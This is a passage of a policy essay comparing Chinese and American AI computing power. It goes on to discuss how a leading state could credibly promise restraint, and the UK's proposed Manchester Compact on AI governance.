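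China is much further behind in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units at one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. From that count they estimated how much electricity the computers could use, and then how many chips were running. They compared the result with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, using the output of one Nvidia H100 chip as the unit.

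| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, in H100 chips | about 81,000 | about 1.1 million |
| Share of Colossus 2 | 7% | 100% |

The Horinger estimate has a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000, and even the top of that range is about an eighth of the figure for Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

Two data centres are too small a sample to compare two countries, but Huawei's sales suggest a similar gap. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Each has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so all of them together would have less than Colossus 2 alone.

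China's shortage should last for some time. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Huawei is short of fast memory, and its chips do less work with the memory they have. Epoch AI, the research group that published both studies, calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

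American policy could quickly shrink the US lead in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. China's electricity supply is also growing, which Yew and Wen think could help narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026). Grid limits, permits and local opposition are making it harder to build in the United States.

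A small lead could still matter if it grew. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect AI to take over AI research. They think even a small lead would then become impossible to close, and the leader could neutralise its opponents' defences using few resources. Rendall and colleagues write that such a decisive advantage could replace anarchy among states with a hierarchy.

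Faster progress produces this result only if the leader improves at a higher rate than the follower. Suppose the follower starts six months behind. If AI capability doubles every six months in both countries, the follower will always have half the leader's capability. If the follower's capability doubles only once a year, the leader will be eight times as capable after two years. A large advantage in computing power could cause such a difference in growth rates.

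Spying and published research would help the follower keep up. According to Hatz, Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project and concluded that key AI ideas would leak even from a project as well guarded as Los Alamos. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

### Promising restraint

A state with an AI lead might try to reassure other states by promising not to abuse that lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival. Such a promise is hard to believe because the leading state may have much more to gain from breaking the promise once it is stronger, and a new government may not share the intentions of the one that made it.

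The paper compares four ways to make a promise costly:

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks the promise | Domination may be worth more than a good reputation |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | An aggressive leader would pay too, to buy time |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever it does | An aggressive leader would pay these as well |
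| Reducible costs, such as a deposit | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping the promise | The deposit may become too small to matter |

For example, losing a deposit worth 3 per cent of a country's yearly output would be serious today. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be worth only 0.3 per cent of yearly output.

The United States could instead place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. American companies would keep using them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promises. The United States might try to recapture the chips, but it would then have to attack the host as well as its original target. A host without nuclear weapons would gain some leverage but would also put itself in some danger.

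*Demonstrating Restraint* also discusses weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, and AI models that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Outsiders would need proof that the leading state had no secret models without these limits, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.

The paper is mainly about reassuring adversaries that might start a war, so even a believable promise might not help non-nuclear states. An AI leader could promise to leave China or Russia alone and still coerce their neighbours. Similarly, in 1968 Dobrynin assured Johnson that the invasion of Czechoslovakia did not affect American interests. A promise would protect a small country only if it covered that country too. A rule that made AI models respect every state's sovereignty would cover small countries,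 if it worked.

American law generally requires the president to notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president can inform only eight congressional leaders, and the law also allows delayed notice. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests setting a firm deadline for notice and informing more committees. These rules would make it harder for an administration to coerce a country without Congress knowing, though Congress might approve the coercion.

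### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to negotiate an international agreement on AI when it leads the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says this "Manchester Compact" would have four parts:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
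- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

The British government is putting this agreement ahead of a dedicated domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

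None of the four parts forbids a state from using AI to coerce another. A government could keep its AI under full human control, report every accident and still use it to break into a neighbour's power grid. The fourth part could cover this only if governments agreed to treat a fellow government as a bad actor.

The second and third parts could still help indirectly, because reports and independent checks might show other countries how large a lead had become while they still had time to respond. They could also provide some of the evidence other countries would need to believe a promise of restraint. But inspectors who check whether models are safe may never see how an intelligence agency uses the models that pass.

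The compact would limit the states most likely to lead only if the United States and China both accepted it. Hatz describes a similar difficulty with the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American superiority. In one study she reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The treaty still did not protect non-nuclear states from their stronger neighbours. Czechoslovakia signed it on 1 July 1968, seven weeks before the invasion.
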